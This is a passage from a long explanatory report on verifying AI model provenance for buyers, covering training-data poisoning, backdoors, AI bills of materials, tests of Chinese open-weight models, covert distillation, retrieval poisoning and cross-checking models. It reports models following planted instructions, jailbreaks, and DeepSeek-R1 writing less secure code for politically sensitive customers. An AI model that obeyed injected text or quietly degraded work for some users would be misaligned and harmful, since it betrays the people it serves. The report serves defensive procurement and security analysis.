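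The G7 list is voluntary, and the agencies behind it say that a bill of materials is not enough on its own. Organisations also need tools that compare it with security warnings. For example, if researchers find poisoned data in a public dataset, a company could search its bills of materials for every model trained on that dataset. The search works only if the suppliers listed the dataset.

Friedman and Leiserson (2026) note in *Driving AI Transparency* that the developers of many of the largest commercial models treat training data and its history as trade secrets. The fields on data origin in an AI bill of materials will therefore probably often be blank for the most widely used models. They also criticise the G7 list for including vaguely defined fields and for calling its elements "minimum" while making none of them mandatory. They support bills of materials for AI and describe several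 companies and open-source projects that already produce them, but they consider the practice immature.

A blank field can still be informative if the supplier explains why it is blank. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which agencies from many countries co-wrote, asks suppliers to state whether missing information is unknown to them or deliberately withheld. A buyer may be able to negotiate access to withheld information under a confidentiality agreement, but this will not help if the supplier does not know where a dataset came from.

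A signed bill of materials can still be inaccurate. According to CISA, the signature assures the recipient that the document is as its author created it. CISA's guidance doesn't cover how to check whether the document is accurate or complete. With ordinary software, a customer can sometimes scan the program for components that the supplier left out. No comparable scan of a model's parameters can recover a full list of its training documents.

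AI models also have more complicated histories than most software. A company might merge two open-weight models, fine-tune the result on a third model's answers and publish it under a new name. Cesarano and Monperrus argue that SLSA and in-toto, the existing systems for signed software histories, cannot represent models built from several others, training that gives different results each time, or work spread across organisations. A buyer may therefore receive a reliable record of only the last step.

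### Independent audits

An audit, in which someone other than the supplier examines the data or the records, can reveal problems that the supplier missed or chose not to disclose. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory found 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion samples that developers had used for the image generator Stable Diffusion and many other models. The researchers could examine it because it was public. Cesarano and Monperrus add that nobody could list all the models built on LAION-5B, so an audit can find a problem in a dataset without establishing who is affected.

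Abusive images and known propaganda are easier to look for than poison, because auditors have examples of them to compare with the data and may have none of the poison. An auditor who reads documents at random is unlikely to find it. A pretraining set of 11 trillion tokens would contain 11 billion documents if each averaged 1,000 tokens, and reading a million of them would give the auditor only about a 2% chance of seeing one of 250 poisoned documents. The auditor would also have to recognise it. Automated searches for repeated phrases cover far more text, but they also return a huge number of product codes, legal notices and other harmless repetitions.

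An audit of the supplier's procedures is more realistic at this scale. The auditor could check who can add data, whether the supplier verifies hashes, and how it investigates suspicious sources. This could make tampering by an insider harder, but it would reveal little about text that strangers posted on websites years earlier.

Buyers need the supplier's cooperation to check a closed dataset. NCSC-NZ suggests writing audit rights into contracts, and NSA and its partners advise buyers to consider requiring a formal certificate that a model's training data contains no *known* compromised data. A supplier could honestly sign it even if the data contained undiscovered poison. The certificate is most useful after an incident, when buyers know which dataset to ask about.

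### Proving which data produced a model

The strongest evidence would connect a dataset to the finished model. Software developers can make a similar connection with a *reproducible build*. They publish a program's components and the instructions for assembling them. A customer then assembles the program and compares its hash with that of the supplier's copy. If the hashes match, the published components produced the supplier's program.

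Retraining a large model to compare hashes would be extremely expensive, and the hashes would probably differ even if the supplier were honest. Cesarano and Monperrus note that developers cannot reproduce trained models bit for bit. Many processors work at once, and small differences in the order of their calculations change how they round numbers. These rounding differences grow as training continues.

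Researchers have proposed checking only parts of a training run. The developer saves the model at regular intervals and records hashes of each saved version and of the data used in between. A checker then picks some intervals, repeats the training on the recorded data from the saved version at the start of each, and sees whether the result is close to the next saved version.

Suppose an insider adds undeclared documents during one of 1,000 training intervals. A checker who repeats 20 intervals has about a 2% chance of including the affected one. Even then, the checker might not notice, because the comparison has to tolerate rounding differences and a few documents may change the parameters very little. The method is better at exposing a supplier that trained on a substantially different dataset from the one it declared.

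A working proof could still reveal that someone had edited the finished model's neurons, as Microsoft's researchers did, because no recorded training step would account for the edit. But if the declared dataset were already poisoned, the proof would only confirm that the model had learned from it. No developer of a leading model appears to offer buyers such a proof.

### Models with open training data

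Models whose developers publish the training data come closest to a working example. The Allen Institute for AI, a US non-profit, publishes the training data for its Olmo models, including Dolma 3, the dataset whose filters Graf and colleagues tested. In its tracker, the AI Accountability Lab gave the best grades to models from Pleias (a French company), the Swiss AI Initiative and OpenLLM France. Maynard, who compared training summaries on a personal blog, reports that the Swiss model Apertus uses public datasets and that its developers say they did not run their own crawler.

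The Allen Institute also offers OLMoTrace, a tool that searches a model's training data for long sequences of words that appear in its answer, and shows the user the documents that contain them. If a model described a new port as purely civilian, the intelligence unit could check whether that wording appears in the provincial press, a shipping company's website or an independent report.

A match between a model's answer and a training document does not prove that the document caused the answer, because the model may have learned the same claim from thousands of other texts. A tool that looks for matching wording also misses claims that the model has paraphrased. It cannot trace omissions either, such as troop movements left out of a summary, because there is no wording to match.

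For that problem, the unit would do better to search the training data directly. If only a few dozen documents mention the port, a linguist could read them all and see whether most come from official media or contain strange instructions. This is one of the few ways to check for slant on an obscure subject before using the model. It requires open data, and the search must include other spellings of the port's name.

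Attackers can study open data too. Graf and colleagues could measure how many planted comments survived Dolma 3's filters because the filtering tools were public, and an attacker could run the same test in advance. Secrecy makes that harder, but it also prevents a buyer from finding poison that has already got through. Openness is clearly better for a buyer trying to establish what a model learned, though the buyer still has to compare the open model's abilities with those of its competitors.

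### Official advice on web data

The May 2025 guidance from NSA and its partners in the US, the UK, Australia and New Zealand covers three risks: the data supply chain, maliciously modified data, and data drift. *Data drift* happens when a model's inputs gradually diverge from its training data. This could happen at the company if a new business application produces logs unlike the old ones.

For lists of web addresses, the agencies recommend the hashes described above. For sites such as Wikipedia, they warn that an attacker can make false edits just before the site takes one of its regular snapshots. They cite an estimate that attackers could have poisoned up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. The site could defend against this by changing the order it copies pages in, or by holding back new edits long enough for volunteers to review them.

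Data crawled from the web is the hardest to check, because nobody has reviewed it and there is no trusted original to compare it with. The agencies advise organisations that cannot examine such data not to use it until some form of trust infrastructure exists. If buyers applied that advice to every model trained on web data, they would have to reject nearly all large language models. For models trained by someone else, however, the agencies recommend seeking assurances from the developer and being cautious where there are none. This is more practical, but a developer's assurance may contain little more than the descriptions in its public summary.

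The agencies suggest adding clean data to outnumber a few poisoned examples, but Souly and colleagues later found that this made little difference to backdoors. The agencies also suggest trusting content that appears on many websites. This would hinder an attacker who controls a single site, but it could favour state propaganda, which many sites republish. A developer who counted copies would need to check whether they came from independent sources.

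The advice on telling drift from an attack has a similar weakness. The agencies say gradual changes in performance suggest drift, while abrupt ones suggest a compromise. But a backdoor planted before the company bought its model would cause no change until the trigger appeared, and then might cause only one wrong ranking. The rule is more useful for detecting when someone starts to interfere with a system that keeps learning.

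The eight-country guidance of March 2026 says organisations should require bills of materials for AI, and that fuller records of each change to a dataset are still being developed. It also warns that attackers are already poisoning training data, but its short case study of poisoning names no victim or dataset. This makes the warning hard to weigh against the lack of publicly confirmed attacks on large language models.

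### Where provenance is within reach

Sceptics can reasonably argue that models trained on the web can never have full provenance. Nobody can vouch for billions of pages written by strangers, and the developers who know most about their data have commercial reasons to disclose little. Better signatures would not solve either problem. A rule that required full provenance before any use would in practice ban large language models, even for tasks like drafting a shift report.

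An organisation can still get good provenance for the data it controls. If an intruder has altered 250 of the company's 20,000 old alerts for fine-tuning, a random sample of 300 has about a 98% chance of including at least one altered alert. The analysts who review the sample must work out the right verdict for each alert from the original logs, because an altered alert will not look suspicious by itself. The review might take a few weeks, which is reasonable before the company lets a model influence which intrusions its staff see.

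The unit can also track its retrieval sources. Friedman and Leiserson caution that a bill of materials lists what a system is built from but cannot capture everything the system does while running, including its use of outside data. The unit would need a separate log of each document's address, retrieval time and hash, along with a stored copy. If a newspaper was later found to have published a forged statement, the unit could find every summary that had used it. An analyst could not tell from the log beforehand that the statement was forged.

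Small specialised models can sometimes have a complete record of their training data. The company could train a simple classifier from scratch on its own labelled alerts, without web text. The classifier could not write an explanation of each ranking, but the company would know where every example came from. Some commercial generative models also use a narrow range of sources. Maynard reports that, according to its developer's summary, the image generator Bria 3.2 was trained only on commercially licensed images.

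For most generative models, however, good records of fine-tuning data cover only the last part of training. The company's model would still start from a pretrained one, and clean fine-tuning does not reliably remove any backdoor in it. The records help the company most against the criminals it usually faces, who can probably reach its ticket system more easily than a supplier's training data. They help the unit less because its opponents write much of the foreign press. Even when a record correctly traces an article to a state newspaper, the analyst cannot use it to find out what the newspaper left out.

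Buyers can also ask about particular risks without demanding the whole dataset. Friedman and Leiserson propose that contracts require suppliers to keep internal records of their data and models, and to use them to answer specific questions. US government contractors already have to certify that they do not use certain hardware from three Chinese companies. The unit could similarly ask whether a supplier had trained on content from a named news network or on the output of a particular model. A false answer could breach the contract or, for a government buyer, lead to a claim for fraud. A supplier without records could answer only that it did not know, and the unit could consider that before choosing the model.

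## Choosing between hosted, open-weight and foreign-made models

No supplier of a leading model gives buyers a full history of its training data. Buyers can still choose how they obtain a model, which affects whom they have to trust and how much of the model they can examine.

### Four ways to obtain a model

| Option | Who could have altered the data or parameters | What the buyer can inspect | Who can change the model later without notice | Who is answerable |
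|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model from a large supplier | The supplier's staff and contractors, people who publish on the web, and the maker of any model it builds on | Prompts and answers | The supplier | The supplier, within the limits of the contract |
| Open-weight model run in-house | The developer's staff and contractors, and people who publish on the web | The parameters, and occasionally the data | Nobody outside the organisation | Usually nobody outside the organisation |
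| Community-modified version | All of those, plus everyone who modified the model | The parameters, and how they differ from the original's | Nobody outside, until the buyer downloads a new copy | Often just an account name |
| Model trained or fine-tuned by the organisation | Its own staff, anyone who can alter its records, and the makers of any base model | Its own data and training steps | Its own staff | The organisation |

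A hosted model gives the invented company a supplier it can hold to a contract, but that supplier can replace the model overnight. The intelligence unit's open-weight model stays as it was when the unit downloaded it, but the unit has to find and fix any flaws itself because the developer has no obligation to help.

Community-modified versions are the hardest to justify for sensitive work because the buyer has to trust the modifier as well as the original developer. People publish them for useful reasons, such as making a model run on cheaper hardware or handle another language. A buyer that needs such a change can often make it in-house, starting from the original model.

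Training a model from scratch gives an organisation the most control but is realistic only for small, specialised models. Fine-tuning a larger model leaves the organisation dependent on whoever pretrained it.

The options also overlap, because a hosted product can contain someone else's open-weight model. Anysphere, which makes the coding platform Cursor, built its flagship model, Composer 2, on a base model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. This became public only after an independent developer identified the base model, according to *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), from the news agency IANS.

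### The House report on Chinese models

A November 2026 report by the Republican chairs of two US House committees covers Anysphere, Airbnb and DoorDash (House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China, 2026). Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, on servers in the United States. One version handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families that cost it at least $5,000 each to run.

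IANS reports that Airbnb and DoorDash had paid no Chinese developer and had no commercial agreement with one. Spending figures are therefore a poor measure of how widely companies use Chinese models. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads over a year on the leading site for open models, according to the news site Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), which summarised part of the report. Downloads are a rough guide to use at best, since engineers never deploy many of the models they download.

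The chairs argue that a model carries its developer's priorities into a company's work, and that Chinese developers increasingly answer to Beijing. They also warn that a model's behaviour and security can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations miss. They worry about dependence too, because some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. They compare the situation to Huawei and ZTE, Chinese firms whose network equipment Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove.

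Replacing a model is only partly like replacing equipment. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months, but said it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. A company can also keep using a model it has already downloaded, even if the developer changes the terms for newer versions. However, a model that someone has renamed and built into another product is harder to find than equipment.

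The chairs also worry that attackers can use Chinese models. Their main example is GLM-5.3, from Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai), which can build complete cyberattacks on its own. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers at Anthropic, a competitor of Zhipu, used simple techniques to bypass the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. This is a good reason for the invented company to strengthen its defences. It matters less to the choice of a model to triage the alerts, because attackers can download GLM-5.3 whatever the company chooses.

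The report makes 12 recommendations. In *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, Smalley (2026) lists the main ones:

- build an American open-weight AI initiative
- set a standard for recording where models come from, and create an AI bill of materials
- bar Chinese-developed models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure
- evaluate Chinese models systematically

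Bot Mutiny adds that the bar would extend to federal systems, with a narrow waiver process. None of this binds buyers yet. If Congress adopted the bar, an American intelligence unit would need a waiver to use a Chinese model, and the company might have to remove such models from its government work. Both would be wise to record now which of their products contain Chinese models.

In *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (August 2026), the Chinese state newspaper Global Times quoted Chinese industry experts who called the inquiry politically driven and warned it would raise costs for American companies. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, so test results are a better guide for a buyer than either side's warnings.

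### US government tests of Chinese models

The main public tests come from CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes a September 2025 comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they processed. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login credentials.

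The same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common *jailbreak*, a way of wording a request to get past a model's refusals, compared with 8% for the American models. Hijacking is the more serious weakness for the company because an intruder can write text that appears in the logs. A jailbreak matters mainly when the person using the model wants a harmful answer.

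A later Chinese model resisted hijacking much better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that none of the publicly available hijacking attacks it tried succeeded against GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system to develop new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds of these than the other open-weight models tested, but fewer than the American hosted models.

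That second comparison tested the products as a buyer would receive them. CAISI ran the American models with their suppliers' extra safeguards switched on, and GLM-5.2 without any. An organisation that runs an open-weight model itself must add such safeguards or do without them. CAISI also warns that Z.ai's hosted service may perform differently from the downloaded model, especially on security tests, so a buyer should look for results on the version it will use.

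NIST reports that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. The amount of slant can depend heavily on the language of the question. When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, its answers agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. An intelligence unit that tested the model only in English would miss most of the slant. CAISI tested answers to questions, so these figures do not measure how often the model would leave something out of a summary.

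In September 2025, one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. By the spring of 2026, according to CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks. V4 Pro ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive, so a buyer would have to measure the cost on its own tasks. V4 Pro was about two months behind the leading American models according to DeepSeek's own results, and about eight months behind according to CAISI's tests, some of which are unpublished.

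CAISI is not neutral in this dispute. Its duties include assessing the AI of US adversaries, and the Commerce Secretary presented the 2025 results as proof that American AI dominates. But CAISI's later findings on GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking and DeepSeek's costs favoured Chinese models, so politics probably does not explain the results.

CAISI's test results can reach the public late. A former US official writing in Just Security says that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, but that the results sat unpublished inside the government. The public evaluation came eight months later.

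### CrowdStrike's study of DeepSeek's code

A model can also do worse work for some users than for others. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) tested whether politically sensitive words affected the security of DeepSeek-R1's code, even when the words were irrelevant to the task. The researchers wrote 50 programming tasks and combined each with 121 descriptions of the customer, such as "for a financial institution based in Tibet". They sent each prompt five times, which produced 30,250 answers per model. They ran the full 671-billion-parameter model outside DeepSeek's app to exclude any filters there.

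A second language model rated the security of each answer. A person also scored 85 of the answers and agreed with the rating model 91% of the time about which code was vulnerable. The rating model's mistakes would tend to hide a real difference rather than create one, unless the sensitive words also affected its ratings.

DeepSeek-R1 produced vulnerable code in 19% of its answers when the prompt had no added description. When the prompt said that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% of answers contained severe vulnerabilities. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, though it is 43%.

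The Tibet result would be weak evidence by itself. Each description produced 250 answers, so the difference is between about 48 insecure answers and 68. If the answers were independent, a gap that large would arise by chance about 3% of the time, so with 120 descriptions, three or four such gaps would be unsurprising. The evidence is stronger because the effect appeared with several related subjects, including Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China.

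In a follow-up, the researchers asked DeepSeek-R1 to build a website for a Uyghur group. It produced a working site with an administrator's page that anyone could open. When they repeated the request, every site had severe flaws, and 35% stored passwords insecurely. The flaws in websites for a football fan club were much less serious. The model also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, sometimes after planning the whole answer in its written reasoning.

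The researchers say they lack the information to determine the cause, but they think it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. They suggest that training it to uphold "core socialist values", as Chinese law requires of AI services, may have taught it to associate certain groups with bad things. Mentioning those groups might then have made it behave badly in general, an effect known as *emergent misalignment*. The researchers have not tested this explanation.

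CrowdStrike calls the sensitive words "triggers", but nothing in the study shows that anyone planted a backdoor. The effect was also a modest change in probability. DeepSeek-R1 dates from January 2025, and newer models may behave differently. A buyer can run a similar test by giving a model the same tasks for different named customers and comparing the code.

### Slant, weak security and deliberate backdoors

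The evidence that some Chinese models are slanted is strong. CAISI measured slant in several of them, and Waight and colleagues showed that training on official Chinese text can slant a model. But slant is not limited to Chinese models or Chinese politics. Lawfare's *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* draws a parallel with an American model. In *Hawkish AI?*, Reynolds, Jensen and Atalan found that DeepSeek's preferences in foreign-policy scenarios resembled those of other models prone to escalation. The unit should therefore test American models for slant too.

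Several Chinese models have also been less secure than American ones, but security varies from model to model. DeepSeek's 2025 models were easy to hijack, but GLM-5.2 resisted every public attack in CAISI's tests. Poor results could be due to careless or hurried safety training, without any hostile intent.

No public evidence shows that a Chinese developer has planted a backdoor in a released model's parameters. Some reports use the word for ordinary software that could send users' data to China. The Center for Internet Security's *DeepSeek*, for example, says researchers found what appeared to be an intentional backdoor in DeepSeek's code, with links to servers controlled by the Chinese government. The House Select Committee on China (2025) made a similar complaint about DeepSeek's app. Running the model on a closed network prevents such transfers but would not affect a behaviour planted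 in training.

A lack of public evidence should reassure the unit only slightly, because a well-made backdoor is hard to find and the House report has a classified annex. The Chinese state may also have good reason to mislead a foreign intelligence service, and a Chinese developer has full control over its model's training. Criminals targeting the company are much less likely to have that kind of access to a model's developer.

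### The case for Chinese open-weight models

Many buyers choose Chinese models because they are cheap, capable and easy to adapt. Bot Mutiny reports that the best American open-weight model came tenth in a recent independent ranking that the committees reviewed, behind six Chinese models. The unit needs a model it can run offline, so it may not be able to use the best American hosted models.

Running a model on servers the buyer controls also protects the buyer's data. IANS reports that even the House committees accept that user data is much less likely to go straight to China when a company hosts Chinese models on American servers. With a hosted American model, by contrast, the provider receives everything the buyer sends.

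Being able to scan the parameters is a further advantage, but a smaller one for the largest models. Microsoft tested its scanner on models with at most 14 billion parameters, while DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion.

A buyer that rejects Chinese models only because their training data is unknown would have to reject most American ones too, since the leading American suppliers do not disclose theirs in useful detail either. Better reasons to treat them differently are that an American buyer can more easily sue an American supplier, and that the Chinese government has more power over a Chinese developer than over a foreign one. For a company, these reasons may not outweigh a large saving on a low-risk task, but for a national-security unit they often will.

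A ban on Chinese models is hard to enforce by name alone. An assessment by the State of Tennessee advises blocking all known versions of DeepSeek, but a list of names would miss a product like Composer 2, which is built on a Chinese model and sold under its maker's own brand. A buyer that wants to exclude Chinese models has to ask each supplier what its product is built on.

### Models that learned from other models

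A model's country of origin does not show where its training data came from. In *distillation*, a developer trains a model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model. In their September 2026 advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, the NSA, CISA and FBI say that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai did this, extracting billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies say the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

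The agencies call distillation itself a legitimate technique, but they object that the companies broke the American suppliers' terms of use and hid their identity behind proxies and resellers. A developer that obtained data this way has a strong reason to leave it out of any public summary. If a reseller handled the requests, the developer may not know exactly which model wrote each answer. NSA, CISA and FBI also report that the companies check for defensive countermeasures. If an American supplier altered some of its answers to spoil the copying, any that those checks missed could leave errors in the new model.

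Distillation can pass on unwanted behaviour as well as ability. CrowdStrike also tested a smaller model that DeepSeek had made by training Llama, an American open-weight model, on DeepSeek-R1's answers. The smaller model showed much the same weaknesses as R1 on sensitive subjects, often in a more extreme form. The more likely explanation is that the answers themselves contained the bias. Subliminal learning probably does not explain it, because the two models had different bases. A buyer who knew only that the model was based on Llama might have taken it for an American model.

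### Questions to put to a supplier

A supplier's answers are most useful when they are specific and the contract makes the supplier responsible for them. The terms below would suit the company's triage model, and the time limits are suggested starting points for negotiation.

| Question | Contract term |
|---|---|
| Which model is the product built on, and who has modified it since? | The supplier names every base model and guarantees that the list is complete |
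| Did the developer train it on other models' answers, and did it have permission? | The supplier names those models and covers the buyer's costs if a legal dispute forces a withdrawal |
| Who can change the training data or the parameters, including contractors? | The supplier keeps access records, and an independent auditor may inspect them |
| Which backdoor tests has this exact version been through, and which kinds of backdoor would they miss? | The supplier provides the results, including false alarms, and allows the buyer to run and publish its own tests |
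| How will the buyer know that the model has changed? | The supplier gives 30 days' notice, except for urgent security fixes, and keeps the old version available while the buyer retests |
| What happens if the supplier finds poisoned data or a backdoor? | The supplier tells the buyer within 72 hours and names the affected versions |
| Where does the model run, and does the supplier train on customers' data? | The supplier keeps the data in agreed locations and does not train on it without written consent |
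| Which of these questions can the supplier not answer? | The supplier states in writing what it does not know and what it is withholding |

The last question is worth asking even if the supplier refuses everything else. If the supplier admits it does not know who labelled its data, the buyer can limit the model's tasks accordingly. A general assurance that the data is "clean" or "responsibly sourced" gives the buyer nothing to check and would be hard to enforce.

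The contract should also let the buyer leave at once if an answer proves false, recover its fees and claim the cost of moving to another model. Suppliers often limit their liability to the fees paid, which could be far less than the damage from one missed intrusion. The buyer can ask for a higher limit for false statements about the model's origin, since the supplier controls what it states. It should not expect a guarantee that the model contains no backdoor, because no supplier could honestly give one.

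A small company may have little power to change a large supplier's standard contract, but it can ask for written answers before it buys and compare them with other suppliers' answers. Government buyers have more leverage and sometimes more help. NIST says CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the US government, to help evaluate AI during federal procurement.

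A free open-weight model may have no supplier to sign anything. If the company rents such a model from a cloud provider, the provider can guarantee which file it runs, that it has not modified the file, and that it will announce any change, but it cannot vouch for the original developer's training data. The unit, running its model alone on a closed network, would have to answer the questions itself from public documents and its own tests, and someone in the unit should sign the answers.

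## How far to trust a model's output when it informs a decision

Even if a contract settles who pays when a model proves faulty, an analyst still has to decide whether to believe the model's summary. A model can be reliable at one task and poor at another, so calling the whole model trustworthy or untrustworthy does not help much. The intelligence unit's model might translate shipping notices almost perfectly but do no better than chance at explaining why a minister cancelled a visit, so the analyst can infer very little about the quality of its explanation from its record on the notices.

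Three questions help in deciding how far to trust an output: how likely an error is, how much harm it would do, and how easily someone could catch it before acting. Untrusted training data makes the likelihood of an error hard to estimate, because a rare planted error barely affects a model's average accuracy. The effort needed to check an output does not depend on the training data. If someone compares every quotation with the original, a false one does little harm, whether it came from an accidental error, a bias or a backdoor.

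Refusing to use a model for anything is reasonable when a buyer knows it has a backdoor, but buyers of most models cannot know whether one is there. Any check on a model's output has to happen before the output takes effect, which is harder with an agent that acts on its own.

### Ranking outputs by how easily people can check them

| Output | How someone can check it | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
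| Code | Run it against tests | Security flaws and anything else the tests do not exercise |
| Quotation | Find it in the original | Missing context, or a false statement in the original |
| Summary of supplied documents | Compare it with the documents | Omissions, unless the checker reads everything |
| Forecast | Wait, and score many forecasts | An error in the forecast that matters today |
| Judgement of intent | Compare it with later evidence, if any appears | Almost anything |

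Code comes first because a computer can do most of the checking and repeat it easily. But the tests have to cover security as well as function. One website that DeepSeek-R1 built for CrowdStrike's researchers worked as requested but let anyone open the administrator's page.

Omissions in a model's summary are hard to catch. A reader can trace each sentence to its source, but finding what was left out means reading the source, and then the model has saved little time. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), a study of an AI assistant in a working security team, cites research with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. In that research, summaries that a model wrote unaided often left out critical details or contained factual errors. When analysts and the model wrote them together, the work could take less effort and the summaries were easier to read.

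An organisation can score forecasts if they are specific and dated, such as "the ships will leave the port by 1 March". After scoring a hundred of them, it will know roughly how accurate the model is, but it will have made its early decisions without knowing this. Judgements of intent are the hardest to check because historians may still disagree about them decades later.

The ranking reflects how much effort it takes to check an output, which is separate from how often the model errs. A model could make more mistakes in code than in forecasts, and the code could still be safer to use because tests catch most of its mistakes.

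### Applying the ranking to the two organisations

A single output often mixes several kinds of claim. Suppose the company's model reports that an account logged in from a new country at 03:12, that this fits the employee's travel, and that the alert is therefore low priority. An analyst can confirm the login in the logs within seconds and the travel with a phone call. The low-priority rating also depends on a judgement about intent, that nobody is misusing the account, which the analyst should treat as a suggestion.

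The company can also check a random sample of the alerts that its model ranks low. If analysts review 5% of them, they have a 5% chance of catching an intrusion that produces one low-ranked alert and a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of catching one that produces 20. Sampling works best against long intrusions, and the company will learn about some of the others when they cause damage.

More of the unit's work falls at the bottom of the table. The unit can safely use its model to find and translate passages about a port, provided that each translation links to the original and a linguist checks the ones that matter. A summary of the week's press needs more care, because a linguist who reads one article in ten in full has only a 10% chance of seeing a single omission. It makes sense to read every article on the most sensitive subjects and sample the rest. The unit should not accept a model's opinion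 on whether a government is bluffing as evidence, though it can ask the model for explanations that its analysts have overlooked.

### How often models guess

Current models differ widely in how often they give a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, takes the questions a model cannot answer correctly and measures the share on which it guesses anyway. The firm published the figure for GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* in November, and the figures for the other three models in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* in October.

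How much guessing matters depends on how many answers the model knows. If it answers a share *a* of the questions correctly and guesses on a share *g* of the rest, the share of its answers that are wrong is:

*P*(wrong | answered) = (1 − *a*)*g* / (*a* + (1 − *a*)*g*)

The last column of the table assumes that every model answers 70% of the questions correctly. That figure is invented to show the effect of guessing.

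| Model | Guesses when it cannot answer correctly | Share of its answers that would be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 18% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 2% |

The unit should give the guessing rate a lot of weight, because its analysts often ask about obscure places and people on which a model has seen little text. But a low guessing rate does not protect against poisoned facts, because a model that has learned a false claim about a port will probably give it as readily as a true one.

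### What retrieval adds

If a model cites the documents it retrieves, an analyst can open them and check a statement about a port, for example, almost as easily as a quotation. But this check confirms only that the claim appears in the document, and an attacker who can add documents can supply both a false answer and its citation.

*PoisonedRAG* (2024), named after retrieval-augmented generation, is the best-known experiment on this. The researchers chose questions and a false answer to each, then planted five texts per question in a collection of millions. The attack succeeded 90% of the time. It has to work in two steps:

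*P*(success) = *P*(the software retrieves a planted text) × *P*(the model adopts the false answer | retrieval)

The size of the collection gives little protection because the software passes only the few best-matching documents to the model. If it passes five, five planted texts can take every place. *ToxicRAG* (2026) studies a harder attack, limited to one planted document per question. That document may have to compete with several legitimate ones, which is closer to the case of someone who gets a single article into the unit's collection.

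Poisoning a retrieval collection is much easier than poisoning training data, because the attacker does not have to get hundreds of documents past a developer's filters or wait for the next model. The planted text works as soon as the software indexes it, and *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that it can also affect later questions and sessions. But the organisation can inspect its collection and delete a bad document, which it cannot do with something a model has learned.

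*Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) proposes filtering out suspect texts before the model reads them. Planted texts tend to overlap heavily with the target question, while legitimate documents usually cover a wider context, and the filter uses this difference to tell them apart. This should help against crude attacks but is less likely to stop an attacker who edits an already relevant document, one of the methods the survey describes.

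The *PoisonedRAG* attacker also knew which questions to target. An intruder at the company can guess them fairly easily, since the triage model runs much the same query for every alert. The company should keep unreviewed tickets and emails out of the collection that the model searches for precedents. The unit cannot exclude foreign newspapers, because it studies them. But it can require two independent sources for each claim in a report, and count five papers that reprint one agency story as a single source.

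### Asking a second model

A common piece of advice is to have a second model check the first. How much this helps depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. If each errs with probability *p*, and *r* is the correlation between their errors, then:

*P*(both err) = *p*² + *r* *p*(1 − *p*)

If two models each err 5% of the time and their errors are independent, both err together 0.25% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both err together about 2.6% of the time, or ten times as often. The table shows what this would mean for 1,000 alerts that each model labels harmful or harmless.

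| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts on which both are wrong | 2 or 3 | 26 |
| Alerts on which they disagree | 95 | 48 |
| Share of the first model's errors that disagreement exposes | 95% | 48% |

The correlated pair would probably seem better in daily use, because it disagrees half as often and gives analysts less to review.

Different models are likely to make some of the same errors, because many developers train on the same web archive and some train on the answers of each other's models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between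 more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although neither company had publicly described a connection. The analysis compared companies, designs and sizes but not training data, so it does not show how much of the similarity comes from shared data.

Adding more models helps less than one might hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. The number of independent votes that *k* such models are worth is:

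*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

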